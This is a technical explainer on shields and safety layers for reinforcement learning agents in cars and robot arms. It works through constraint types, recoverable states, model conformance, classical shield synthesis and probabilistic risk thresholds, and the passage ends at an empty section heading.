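# Shields and safety layers for reinforcement learning in driving and robot manipulation

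## How a shield works with a learning agent

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A program called the agent tries actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. A shield is a separate component that checks each action the agent proposes and lets only those that pass its safety check reach the system. Control engineers usually call it a safety filter or safety layer, mostly where the actions are continuous quantities such as torque or steering angle.

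The idea has two origins. In formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems, Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed in 2015 to compute a shield from a specification and attach it to a running system. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted this to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). Control engineers developed much the same design, which they called run time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with an example from May 2016, when a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 and the plane's ground-collision system levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the desert.

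At each step of the learning loop, the agent receives the state $s$, which for a car might be its speed and the distance to whatever is ahead. Its policy $\pi$, the rule it is learning, picks an action $a$. The environment then moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s'|s,a)$ and returns a reward $r$. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent's goal as maximizing the expected return, $J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The agent isn't told which action was right, so it has to explore. Early in training its exploration is close to random, which is much less tolerable on a road than in a video game.

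### Limits on each step and limits on the total

Suppose a robot arm sands a panel that may crack if the contact force exceeds 50 newtons. An engineer could require that the force never exceed 50 newtons. This is a state-wise constraint, which must hold in every state visited. Or the engineer could allow at most ten violations a day on average. This is a cumulative constraint, which limits an expected total. If the cost $c_t$ measures the violation at step $t$, the state-wise constraint requires $c_t \le w$ at every $t$, and the cumulative constraint requires $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t] \le d$. Researchers call a decision problem with a cumulative constraint a constrained Markov decision process.

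The two rules permit very different behavior from the arm. An arm that stays within the force limit for nine days and exceeds it a hundred times on the tenth averages ten violations a day, so it passes the cumulative test. Cumulative budgets suit quantities that add up, such as energy use. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) makes the same distinction and reserves per-step limits for accidents and damage. In *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) give the example of a robot that may release a glass only over a stable surface. Averaging violations of that rule isn't useful, because the first one breaks the glass.

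*FISAR* (2020) points out that a state-wise rule can be turned into a cumulative one by counting each violation as 1, dropping the discount over a finite episode, and setting the budget to zero. In practice, the two differ in how they are enforced. Algorithms for cumulative limits estimate an average from samples and push it towards the budget, and *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) warns that many of them do not by themselves keep each trajectory inside the safe set. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) falls between the two because it bounds the expected cost at every step, which is stricter than bounding the sum but still limits only an average. If the bound allows a violation probability of 0.001 per step, an arm that makes twenty decisions a second may exceed its force limit about once every fifty seconds.

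### Why a penalty is not enough

The cheapest way to tell an agent about a constraint is to subtract something from its reward when it violates one. The size of the penalty matters, and *ROSARL* (2023) describes the dilemma: too small and the agent behaves unsafely, too large and it may learn slowly. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, worked out a sufficient size for deterministic systems. Let the agent receive $-C$ at every step for ever once it has violated the constraint, and let $H$ be the longest time for which a doomed system can put off its violation. Then every optimal policy takes only safe actions if

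$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}.$$

The penalty $C$ must be larger when the disaster is further away, because discounting reduces the weight of later penalties. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the required $C$ is about 0.11 for a delay of ten steps, 1.73 for a hundred steps, and roughly 150 for five hundred.

A penalty can make the *optimal* policy safe, but the agent may act unsafely before it finds that policy. As Thomas and colleagues note, an agent without a predictive model has to commit some violations before it learns to avoid them. A robot arm, for example, must press too hard before it learns not to. Schemes that tune the penalty automatically have the same problem because they raise it only after the agent has exceeded the safety limit. *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (2017) notes that penalty methods in general guarantee the constraint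 only at convergence. Even a converged policy may encounter states unlike any it trained on.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, compares shielded and unshielded agents steering a delivery drone across a grid. The grid also contains a second drone, which the shield's model treats as hostile. Both agents lose reward for collisions. Averaged over five runs, the unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward to the shielded agent, but it collided while learning. The shielded agent never collided and converged in a fraction of the time. Because the experiment uses a grid world with an exact model, it proves little about cars, but it shows that a collision penalty alone does not prevent collisions during learning.

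Penalties still have one advantage, which is that they need no model of the system. A penalty may well be the sensible choice when a violation means only a dropped foam block, or when all the training happens in simulation and the finished policy gets its own check.

### Recoverable states

A shield must check more than whether the next state breaks the rule, because a state can obey the rule and still make a violation unavoidable. If a car is 20 metres from a wall, travelling at 20 metres per second, and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, its stopping distance is $v^2/2b = 400/16 = 25$ metres. Even with the brakes fully on, it hits the wall 1.4 seconds later at about 9 metres per second. A shield that checked only for imminent contact would have approved every action until just before the crash, when no action could prevent it.

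A state is recoverable if some sequence of actions keeps the constraint satisfied from then on. For this car, with the wall straight ahead and no room to steer, the recoverable states are those with $v^2 \le 2bd$, where $d$ is the distance left. At 20 metres, the car can stop in time if its speed is 17.9 metres per second or less. Hobbs and colleagues separate the constraint set (the car has not hit the wall) from the safe set inside it (the car can still stop), and call states in the constraint set but outside the safe set inevitable collisions. The largest safe set that any controller could achieve is the viability kernel. Its shape depends on the brakes and the physics, so an engineer who knows exactly which states are forbidden may still not know which are recoverable.

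Safe states are harder to define when there are other road users, because the right action may depend on what they do. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore treats the environment as an opponent. A state is dangerous if the environment can force a violation whatever the agent does, and safe otherwise.

For most real systems, engineers cannot compute the full set of recoverable states, so they use a subset. They fix one fallback controller, such as full braking, and accept only the states from which it keeps the system within the constraint and brings it to a known resting set within a given time. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines its recoverable set this way. The method is cautious. If braking is the only fallback, the set excludes a car that could swerve round an obstacle but could not stop before it.

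### Safe actions and the induction

An action is safe if every next state possible under the model is in $K$, the set of recoverable states. This must hold for all the disturbances in the model, such as gusts, sensor error or another driver's choices.

1. The system starts in $K$.
2. If the state at step $t$ is in $K$, at least one safe action exists. Otherwise the environment could answer any action by forcing the system out of $K$, and the state would not have been recoverable.
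3. The shield lets only safe actions through, so the state at step $t+1$ is in $K$ as well.

Every state in $K$ satisfies the constraint, so by induction the constraint holds at every step. The first proposition in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) is a version of this result for episodes of finite or infinite length.

As an example of the rule, suppose the same car is now 30 metres from the wall and the agent makes a decision every tenth of a second. It selects acceleration.

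| Step | Distance, speed | Candidate action | Distance left afterwards | Distance needed to stop | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 m, 20.0 m/s | accelerate at 3 m/s² | 28.0 m | 25.8 m | safe |
| 2 | 28.0 m, 20.3 m/s | accelerate at 3 m/s² | 25.9 m | 26.5 m | unsafe |
| 2 | 28.0 m, 20.3 m/s | hold speed | 26.0 m | 25.8 m | safe |
| 3 | 26.0 m, 20.3 m/s | hold speed | 23.9 m | 25.8 m | unsafe |
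| 3 | 26.0 m, 20.3 m/s | brake at 8 m/s² | 24.0 m | 23.8 m | safe |

By the third step, only braking at about 7.2 metres per second squared or harder passes the check. If the brakes stay fully on, the car stops about 20 centimetres short of the wall.

The induction assumes nothing about the agent's policy, so its conclusion holds even if the policy is untrained, badly trained or random. A shield can therefore protect a system starting at the first step of training. For the same reason, Hobbs and colleagues stress that developers need not repeat the safety verification each time they change the controller behind the filter. $K$ does not have to be complete either. It can be any control-invariant set inside the constraint, meaning any set in which some controller can keep the system indefinitely. Accordingly, the definitions given by Krasowski and colleagues allow the check to reject safe actions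 but never to pass unsafe ones.

The induction holds only if the first state is actually safe and the model covers what can happen in reality. On a wet road where the brakes can slow the car by only 5 metres per second squared, the car in the table needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. It was already unable to stop in time at step 1, but the shield still approved the acceleration.

### Before the agent or after it

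An engineer can place the shield before or after the agent. A shield placed before the agent computes the list of safe actions in the current state, and the agent chooses from that list, a technique known as action masking. A shield placed after the agent checks the action the agent proposes. If the action is safe, the shield passes it on; otherwise it sends a substitute, which may be a fixed fallback such as braking or the safe action closest to the proposal. Alshiekh and colleagues call the two arrangements preemptive and post-posed shielding; more recent papers use the terms pre-shield and post-shield.

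The guarantee is the same whether the shield acts before or after the agent chooses. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) shows how to turn one form into the other. The pre-shield's list consists of the actions that the post-shield would leave unchanged. The choice between them is usually a matter of convenience. A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a mask, such as the masked versions of proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning. A post-shield works with any agent, including a finished policy that cannot be retrained, and the agent does not need any information about the shield. Without that information, though, training can suffer, because when the shield replaces an action, the agent attributes the resulting reward to the action it originally chose.

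Both forms need a rule for when no action passes. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a toolkit whose pre-shield offers the lowest-risk actions in that case. This is a reasonable way to limit harm, but the guarantee no longer covers what happens afterward.

### Hard, probabilistic and empirical claims

Published systems all tend to call themselves safe, and they mean at least three different things by it.

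A hard claim is that no violation can occur as long as the stated assumptions hold. The induction supports such claims, but they depend heavily on the assumptions. The model must be conformant, which means that its predicted behaviours include every behaviour of the real system that matters for safety. For the hardware, *Physical AI* (2026) lists control deadlines, sufficiently fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, and a fallback for when the optimisation inside the filter fails. The shield works on the state it receives, so it cannot compensate when a pedestrian in the camera image is classified as a shadow. Pranger and Könighofer, who work on shields themselves, count the difficulty of building an adequate model among the main reasons why reinforcement learning practitioners have so far made little use of shields.

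A probabilistic claim limits the chance of a violation, and it means little without a time span. At ten steps a second, a one-in-a-million chance per step amounts to about one violation every 28 hours. Shields commonly approve an action if the risk over a set number of steps would stay below a threshold, assuming the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. Agents do not behave that way. They may take another approved risk at the next step, and another after that, so the total risk can exceed the threshold even though every action passed its check.

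Heck and colleagues prove that when a specification tolerates some probability of failure, a shield cannot always be both safe and free of needless interference. In their example, the system enters one of two states with equal probability, each state offers an action that leads to certain failure, and the specification tolerates an overall failure probability of 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the states meets the specification, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. The shield observes only the state that occurred, so it cannot tell the two policies apart and must either interfere with the acceptable one or allow the unacceptable one. If the specification requires absolute safety, a shield can be both safe and free of needless interference.

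Most shields that learn their safety check from data make empirical claims, which report what happened in tests. For example, Zhao and colleagues' Unrolling Safety Layer (2022) reached zero violations on several benchmarks after training. A formal guarantee would require its learned cost estimate to be exact, which they consider hard to prove. For a system too complex to model, test results may be the only evidence available. But this result covers only the test conditions and the period after training, so it doesn't show that a robot would be safe while learning on real hardware.

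## Writing the constraint and bounding the model

A designer must define "safe" and bound how far the real system may depart from its model before computing which actions are safe. A mistake in either the definition or the bound carries through to the finished shield, because every later proof relies on both.

### From a requirement to an inequality

A shield's constraint must be a condition on quantities the shield can measure or calculate. It is usually written as a function $g$ with $g(s,a)\le 0$ whenever the constraint holds. For the sanding arm, $g = F - 50$, where $F$ is the contact force in newtons. If several conditions must all hold, the largest of their $g$ values must be at most zero. If at least one must hold, the smallest value must be at most zero.

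"Do not injure anyone" takes more work. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, turned it into a limit on energy: each link of a robot arm must either be unable to touch a person or carry too little kinetic energy to hurt the body part it might hit. For one link and one hand this amounts to

$$g(s,a)=\min(\delta-d,\; T-T_{\max})\le 0,$$

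where $d$ is the smallest possible distance between them, $\delta$ a small margin, $T$ the link's kinetic energy and $T_{\max}$ the limit. The limits come from an ISO robot standard and from injury studies. They are 0.49 joules for a blunt link against a hand, 0.11 for a blunt link against the face, and 0.02 for an edge that clamps a hand. With an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms, the figure for their arm in one collision test, those energies correspond to speeds of about 0.48, 0.23 and 0.10 metres per second.

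The choice of which quantity to limit matters as much as the value of the limit. The standard also has a simpler rule, for blunt robots only, that counts any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe. Thumm and colleagues object that heavy robots exceed the force limits even at that speed. The rule would be far too lax for an edge, because at 0.25 metres per second the same arm has 0.13 joules of kinetic energy, more than six times the clamping limit.

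### Rules with memory

Some rules depend on what happened earlier. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a hot-water tank whose inlet valve must keep each new setting for at least three one-second steps, to limit wear. The water level and the valve's position do not reveal whether the valve may move now. A counter does. Let $c$ be the number of further steps for which the valve must stay put:

- When an action moves the valve, set $c$ to 2.
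- Otherwise, reduce $c$ by one until it reaches zero.
- Let $g = c$ for any action that moves the valve, and $g = 0$ for any action that leaves it alone.

Adding the counter to the state turns the rule "once closed, stay closed for three steps" into a state-wise constraint. Alshiekh and colleagues write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences, and translate it into an automaton whose state replaces the counter.

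The counter also changes which water levels are recoverable. Up to 2 litres can flow in each second while none flows out, so opening the valve can commit the tank to six more litres. The level must stay below 100 litres, so the shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93. The agent should receive the counter as part of its input, because otherwise the same action can have different effects in situations that look identical to the agent.

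Delay should be treated the same way. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano et al., 2026) describes a brake test bench whose hydraulic pressure responds about 0.14 seconds, or nine time steps, after the command. The model's state includes the nine most recent pressures. A shield for such a brake would also have to store the commands that have been sent but have not yet taken effect, since the agent can no longer cancel them.

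A shield cannot enforce every rule, even with a counter. No finite record violates "the robot eventually reaches its dock", so there is no step at which a shield could detect a violation. Adding a deadline solves this problem. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) adds a countdown to the state and requires the robot to be at rest inside the goal region when the countdown expires.

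### Bounding what the model leaves out

A model for shielding predicts $s' = f(s,a,w)$, where $w$ stands for everything unknown and may take any value in a set $W$. Thumm and colleagues assume limits on the error and delay in measuring the person's pose, on the robot arm's error in following its path, and on the speed of approaching body parts, which they set at 1.6 metres per second based on a safety standard. They also assume that nobody deliberately moves into a painful contact.

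The shield has to add these bounds together. Suppose a camera locates a hand to within 2 centimetres, the image is 50 milliseconds old, and the arm needs 200 milliseconds to stop. If the hand can move at 160 centimetres per second, it could be $2 + 160 \times 0.25 = 42$ centimetres from its measured position by the time the arm stops. The shield therefore has to keep the moving arm out of a sphere of that radius around the measured position.

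Standards can supply a bound on human speed. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that regulators should set the values that bound other drivers' behaviour, because each value amounts to an assumption that a driver may lawfully make about everyone else. Bounds on the machine's own errors should come from measurement.

### Checking the model against recordings

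A conformant model can be crude, as long as its bounds are wide enough to contain what the real system does. The most common definition, reachset conformance, requires for every test case $m$ and time step $k$ that

$$\mathcal{Y}_k^{(m)}(\text{real system}) \subseteq \mathcal{Y}_k^{(m)}(\text{model}),$$

where $\mathcal{Y}_k$ is the set of outputs the system can produce at step $k$. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), this is both necessary and sufficient for safety properties to carry over from the model to the system.

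Lützow, Urbano and colleagues establish it from recordings in four steps:

1. Build an ordinary model that predicts a single trajectory.
2. Add unknown terms wherever the model could be wrong, such as the friction, the starting state or the sensor readings.
3. Run tests on the real system and record the starting state, the inputs and the outputs.
4. Enlarge $W$ until the model's reachable sets contain every recorded output, while keeping those sets as small as possible. With suitably shaped bounds, this is a linear program.

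In the earlier example, the car's model brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If test stops give values between 7.4 and 8.3, the smallest interval that contains the differences from the model is $w \in [-0.6, 0.3]$. The shield must use 7.4, so the stopping distance from 20 metres per second grows from 25 to 27 metres. For robots that touch things, the model has to switch between free motion and contact. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) fits the parameters and bounds of such a model together.

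Lützow and colleagues recorded eight braking runs from 100 kilometres per hour on a brake bench, including one with a wet disc, one with a corroded disc and several after hot running-in. No single conventional model fitted them all well. A conformant model built from six of the runs enclosed those six and the two held-out runs. The held-out runs were a mild test, since both were dry and started at moderate temperatures, while the wet and corroded runs had helped to set the bounds.

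Reachset conformance checks each time step separately, so it is too weak for some rules. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) gives the example of a pendulum at rest that receives one unknown nudge, after which the model's angle is $+a$ at both of the next two steps or $-a$ at both. A real pendulum that went from $+a$ to $-a$ would still pass the reachset check, because each angle is in the reachable set at its own step. Rules about the order of events require trace conformance, under which the model must reproduce each recorded output sequence as a whole. Under simulation conformance, the model must reproduce the states as well as the outputs. This comes closest to what a shield's induction requires, but checking it requires measurements of the full state.

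Where the unknown terms enter the model also matters. Suppose the pendulum model allows for error only in the torque. If a recorded angle breaks the model's rule for updating angles, no bound on the torque error can account for it, and the linear program for simulation conformance has no solution. The engineer can use this failure to detect that the model lacks a source of error.

### What finite recordings cannot establish

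No finite set of recordings proves conformance, because the next run may leave the bounds. Statistics can limit how often. If an engineer fits $d$ widths to $n$ independent test runs, the expected share of new runs that stay inside the bounds is at least

$$1-\frac{d}{n+1}.$$

For the brake model, with six widths and six runs, this guarantees only about 14 per cent coverage. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues accept that useful guarantees would take many more tests. For the pendulum, with five widths, 500 runs support a claim of 95 per cent coverage at a confidence above 99.9999 per cent, and 98 per cent coverage at the same confidence takes about 1,160 runs. Guaranteeing an expected share of escapes of one run in a million would take about five million runs. Recordings alone are therefore a poor basis for a hard claim, and engineers usually add a margin justified from physics.

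The formula also assumes that the test runs and later use come from the same distribution. This assumption is hard to meet in reinforcement learning because the agent keeps changing its behaviour and often tries inputs that no test engineer would. All eight brake tests commanded the same constant pressure, so they cannot be used to estimate coverage for an agent that pumps the brakes. Signal processing can narrow the guarantee further. Lützow and colleagues filtered the recordings from an industrial robot before fitting, so their guarantee covers only the filtered signals.

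Changes to the system can also invalidate the bounds. When the brake engineers doubled one gain in the pressure controller, the next recording fell outside the old reachable sets between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds into the run. Refitting widened the bound on the pressure dynamics from 1.30 to 1.71 and the bound on the torque measurement from 0.27 to 0.73. Until recordings of the changed system exist, Lützow and colleagues advise widening the old bounds by a margin based on engineering judgement, which carries no statistical guarantee. The shield must use the same reachability calculation as the fitting, or a more cautious one, because a tighter calculation could exclude behaviour that the fitting had counted as covered.

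### Which collisions the system answers for

Even perfect bounds cannot guarantee that a vehicle in traffic will never be in a collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car surrounded by others on a multi-lane road. It cannot prevent one of them from driving into it. A car could avoid all such situations only by never leaving the parking lot, so engineers choose a weaker guarantee.

| Promise | What the robot ensures | What it assumes about others | What can still happen |
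|---|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It hits nothing stationary | Nothing | Collisions with moving things |
| Passive safety | It is at rest before any collision | A maximum speed | It stops where others cannot avoid it |
| Passive friendly safety | It is at rest and has left others room to stop | Also a reaction time and a minimum braking power | Others fail to brake |
| Legal safety | It causes no collision | Lawful or reasonable behaviour | Others cause a collision |

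Mitsch and colleagues gave the first three definitions and proved that each holds for a class of robot controllers. Passive safety fits the inequality form directly, as $g = \min(v,\delta-d)\le 0$, where $v$ is the robot's speed and $d$ its distance to the nearest obstacle. It suits a slow robot or an arm, for which standing still is nearly always harmless. It is a poor constraint on a motorway, since a car that stops in the fast lane satisfies it. Passive friendly safety partly solves this problem. If a forklift moves at 3 metres per second, its driver reacts within half a second and it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the robot must leave it $1.5 + 2.25 = 3.75$ metres to stop.

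Legal safety assumes that other people's behaviour stays within a set $W$ of what they may reasonably do, and the vehicle is responsible for every collision that happens within that set. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that, as well as avoiding blame, the car should compensate for reasonable mistakes by others and avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another. The proof depends on what counts as reasonable. If the car ahead brakes harder than the assumed maximum, the proof no longer applies and the cars may collide, whoever is at fault.

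### What wide bounds cost

Making a bound more generous enlarges $W$, which can remove safe actions but never add any, because an action is safe only if it works for every $w$ in $W$. In the example of the hand, doubling the assumed speed to 3.2 metres per second enlarges the sphere from 42 to 82 centimetres. An arm working 60 centimetres from a person then has no safe motion and stands still. Similarly, a car that allows for unlimited braking by the vehicle ahead must set its following distance as if that vehicle were already stationary, which makes normal traffic impossible.

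Thumm and colleagues measured this loss of performance in 2024. They recorded six people doing tasks such as stacking blocks and driving screws beside a stationary arm, then simulated how much of its planned path the arm would have completed under different safety rules. An arm that stopped whenever anyone came within 1.17 metres of its base completed 6.8 per cent. Predicting where the person could be, and stopping only at the last possible moment, raised this to 59.2 per cent. Allowing contact below the clamping limits raised it to 82.3 per cent, and working out whether a contact could clamp the person at all raised it to 92.6 per cent. The rise from 59.2 to 82.3 per cent came from changing the requirement from no contact to no injury. The other gains came from better information about the person and the contact. This is usually the better way to recover lost performance, because loosening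 a bound without new evidence weakens the guarantee.

### Signs of a bad specification

The most dangerous fault in a constraint is leaving out a hazard, because the shield then permits the harm while working as designed. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested automated vehicles on real roads with virtual traffic, in 15 scenarios built to provoke traffic violations. More than half of the systems failed to yield properly to road users with priority, including emergency vehicles and pedestrians at marked crossings. The study suggests that many driving systems represent other road users as physical objects and leave out who has priority. A shield whose only constraint is "do not collide" would have the same gap. It would let a car pull out in front of an ambulance as long as the ambulance could be relied on to brake. Engineers can look for such gaps by first listing the harms, then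 checking that each one violates at least one inequality.

Constraints can also contradict each other. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a rule that a car should speed up a little when another approaches fast from behind. If the car ahead is braking at the same moment, no acceleration satisfies both this rule and the duty to brake. Their own rules for following traffic avoid this conflict because each nearby car imposes only an upper limit on acceleration, so obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. In general, if no state is recoverable, either the constraints conflict or the bounds are too wide. If only states at rest are recoverable, the specification is consistent but useless.

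For this reason, Mitsch and colleagues prove that their robots can make progress as well as avoid collisions. Their proof for stopping at a waypoint needs a goal region longer than $V\varepsilon + V^2/2b$, where $V$ is the approach speed, $\varepsilon$ the reaction time and $b$ the braking power. At 1 metre per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 1 metre per second squared, the region must be longer than 60 centimetres. If the specification allows only 40 centimetres, the robot must approach more slowly, and 0.7 metres per second is slow enough. The proof for crossing an intersection also assumes that the obstacle keeps moving at some minimum speed, because no controller can cross if an obstacle blocks the intersection forever.

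## Computing a shield for a finite model

If a system has finitely many states and actions, a computer can find its recoverable states exactly by checking every state. This produces a table of the safe actions in each state, so the shield only has to look up the current state's row while the system runs. Later papers call this classical shielding, after the construction that Alshiekh and colleagues published in 2017.

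### From a rule to a table of actions

The construction has five steps:

1. The engineer writes the rule as a safety automaton, a machine with finitely many states. It reads one observation and one action at each step and enters an error state as soon as the sequence breaks the rule. For the hot-water tank, three observations are enough: the level is below 1 litre, between 1 and 99 litres, or above 99.
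2. The engineer describes the environment with a second automaton, the abstraction, which tracks what observations can follow what actions. It may allow more than the real environment can do, but never less.
3. The computer combines the two automata into a game. In each round the environment picks an observation and the system answers with an action. The system loses if the sequence breaks the rule while the environment keeps to the abstraction.
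4. The computer finds the winning region, which contains every game state from which the system can avoid losing for ever, whatever the environment does. These are the recoverable states.
5. For each of them, the computer stores the actions that keep the game inside the region.

The game for the tank has 602 states. The shield keeps the inlet valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. This threshold is not written in the rule, but it follows from it because a valve that closes must stay closed for three seconds, during which up to a litre a second can flow out.

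Step 4 works by elimination. Let $K_0$ be the set of states that satisfy the constraint. Each pass keeps only the states that still have a way to stay in the set:

$$K_{i+1}=\{s\in K_i : \text{some action leads only to states in } K_i\}.$$

Each pass can only remove states from the set, so in a finite model the passes eventually stop changing it. The remaining states form the largest control-invariant set inside the constraint.

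### A car and a wall

As an example, suppose a car has speed $v$ from 0 to 4 and is at a distance $g$ from 0 to 19 from a wall, both whole numbers, which gives 100 states. At each step the car brakes, holds its speed or accelerates, which changes $v$ by $-1$, 0 or $+1$. It cannot brake below 0 or accelerate above 4. It then moves forward, which reduces $g$ by the new $v$. To be safe, the car must never let $g$ fall below 0.

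Braking always leaves the car with the most room, so a state survives a pass exactly when braking leads to a state that survived the pass before. The smallest surviving gap at each speed develops like this:

| Speed | At the start | After pass 1 | After pass 2 | After pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

If the car brakes in the state $v=3$, $g=2$, it moves two cells and arrives at $v=2$, $g=0$. It touches the wall but doesn't break the rule, so the first pass keeps $v=3$, $g=2$. The same pass removes $v=2$, $g=0$, because even a braking car moves one more cell from there. In the second pass, no action from $v=3$, $g=2$ leads to a remaining state, so the computer removes it too.

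A fourth pass changes nothing, and 90 of the 100 states remain. A car that keeps braking from speed $v$ moves $v-1$ cells, then $v-2$, and so on down to zero, so the recoverable states are those with

$$g \ge (v-1)+(v-2)+\dots+1 = \frac{v(v-1)}{2}.$$

The row of the shield's table for $v=2$, $g=3$ follows from this:

| Action | New speed | New gap | Gap needed at the new speed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
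| Brake | 1 | 2 | 0 | allowed |
| Hold | 2 | 1 | 1 | allowed |
| Accelerate | 3 | 0 | 3 | blocked |

Accelerating would not break the rule at this step, but the car would then be at the wall with a speed of 3.

### What the theorems cover

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that if a run starts in the winning region and the environment behaves as the abstraction allows, the shielded system never breaks the rule and the shield always has an action available. The proof uses the same induction as before, with the winning region as $K$.

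They also prove that the shield interferes minimally, meaning that it blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything seen so far, that action leads to a violation with non-zero probability whatever the agent does afterwards. The real environment may be much safer, so a shield built on a crude abstraction can block most of the actions the agent chooses and still interfere minimally in this sense.

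If the environment does something that the abstraction excludes, the system wins the game automatically, because it only has to work in environments that match the model. The shield then allows every action from that moment on. In the example, this would happen if ice carried the car further than its speed allows. The software should detect such a mismatch, raise an alarm and hand over to a fallback controller.

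### The first experiments

The 2017 experiments were four small simulations. In a 9 by 9 grid world, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. In a 15 by 9 grid, it had to avoid a moving opponent. Computing the shield took 2 seconds for the first grid and 0.6 seconds for the second. Only the unshielded robots ever received negative rewards. In the larger grid, only one variant found the best path. Its agent submitted a ranked list of three actions, the shield executed the first safe one, and the agent received no penalty for corrections.

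The driving test took place in a square of 480 by 480 pixels, where a car learned to drive clockwise round a block. It moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. With 48 headings at each of the 230,400 positions, there would be about 11 million states. The shield's only input, however, was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall, and synthesising it took 2 seconds. Such a coarse input can work because the car's tightest turn has a radius of about 23 pixels, so a car that starts turning 60 pixels from a wall can avoid it. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of the run.

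In the video game Seaquest, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing too early without any rescued divers. The agent scored about as well as before and never broke either rule. The agent saw only the screen, but the shield took its inputs directly from the simulator, so it did not have to interpret images. For the water tank, synthesis took less than a second, and the shielded agents reached an optimal policy much faster than the unshielded ones.

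More recent tests have used larger models, with up to 87,000 states in Heck and colleagues' 2026 experiments. Most of these models are still grid worlds or simple games, and a real car has far more states than any of them.

### Computing the risk of an action

Suppose the car's brakes sometimes fail, leaving its speed unchanged for a step. A hard shield has to allow for the worst case, in which they fail every time. No moving car is then recoverable, so the shield keeps the car parked forever. If the engineer knows that the brakes fail one time in ten, independently at each step, a probabilistic shield can use that number.

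Let $V(s)$ be the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from state $s$. The risk of an action is the average of $V$ over the states it may lead to:

$$\text{risk}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V(s').$$

At $v=2$, $g=3$, the three actions now compare as follows:

| Action | Possible results | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | $v=1$, $g=2$ (90%) or $v=2$, $g=1$ (10%) | $0.9\times0.001+0.1\times0.19=0.0199$ |
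| Hold | $v=2$, $g=1$ | 0.19 |
| Accelerate | $v=3$, $g=0$ | 1 |

A car at $v=2$, $g=1$ avoids the wall only if its brakes work twice in a row, which has a probability of 0.81, so it hits the wall with probability 0.19. At $v=1$, $g=2$, it hits the wall only if the brakes fail three times in a row. A shield with a threshold of 0.05 would allow only braking.

Tempest, the tool that Pranger and Könighofer develop, calculates these risks for every state and action before training starts. The user supplies the property, the threshold and a model written in PRISM, a language for describing probabilistic systems. The Python library tempestpy then attaches the shield to a standard learning environment. The user must also write a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. This function deserves as much testing as the model, because an error in it makes the shield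 look up the risks for the wrong state.

### Why a threshold per step is not enough

The risks that a shield allows add up over an episode. If an agent runs a risk of 0.0001 at each of 1,000 steps, the probability of at least one violation is $1-0.9999^{1000}$, or about 9.5 per cent.

An example from Heck and colleagues shows that an agent can exceed the risk threshold even when each of its actions passes the check. In the first two of three stages, the agent can choose a safe action or one that fails with probability 0.1. The last stage fails with probability 0.1 whatever the agent does. Each risky action has a calculated risk of $0.1+0.9\times0.1=0.19$, because the calculation assumes safe behaviour afterwards. Both risky actions pass a threshold of 0.2, but an agent that takes both fails with probability 0.271.

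Pranger and Könighofer write that their shield provably enforces its threshold. This holds for the risk of each action when that risk is at or below the threshold, but not for the risk over a whole run. In their test beside a field of lava, with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the shielded agents still slipped into the lava a few times.

An agent can far exceed its failure limit when the shield checks each step separately. Heck and colleagues tested a reward-seeking agent on a power-management task with a failure limit of 1 per cent. The shield allowed every action, and the agent failed 47.9 per cent of the time, the same rate as with no shield.

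### Guarantees for a whole run

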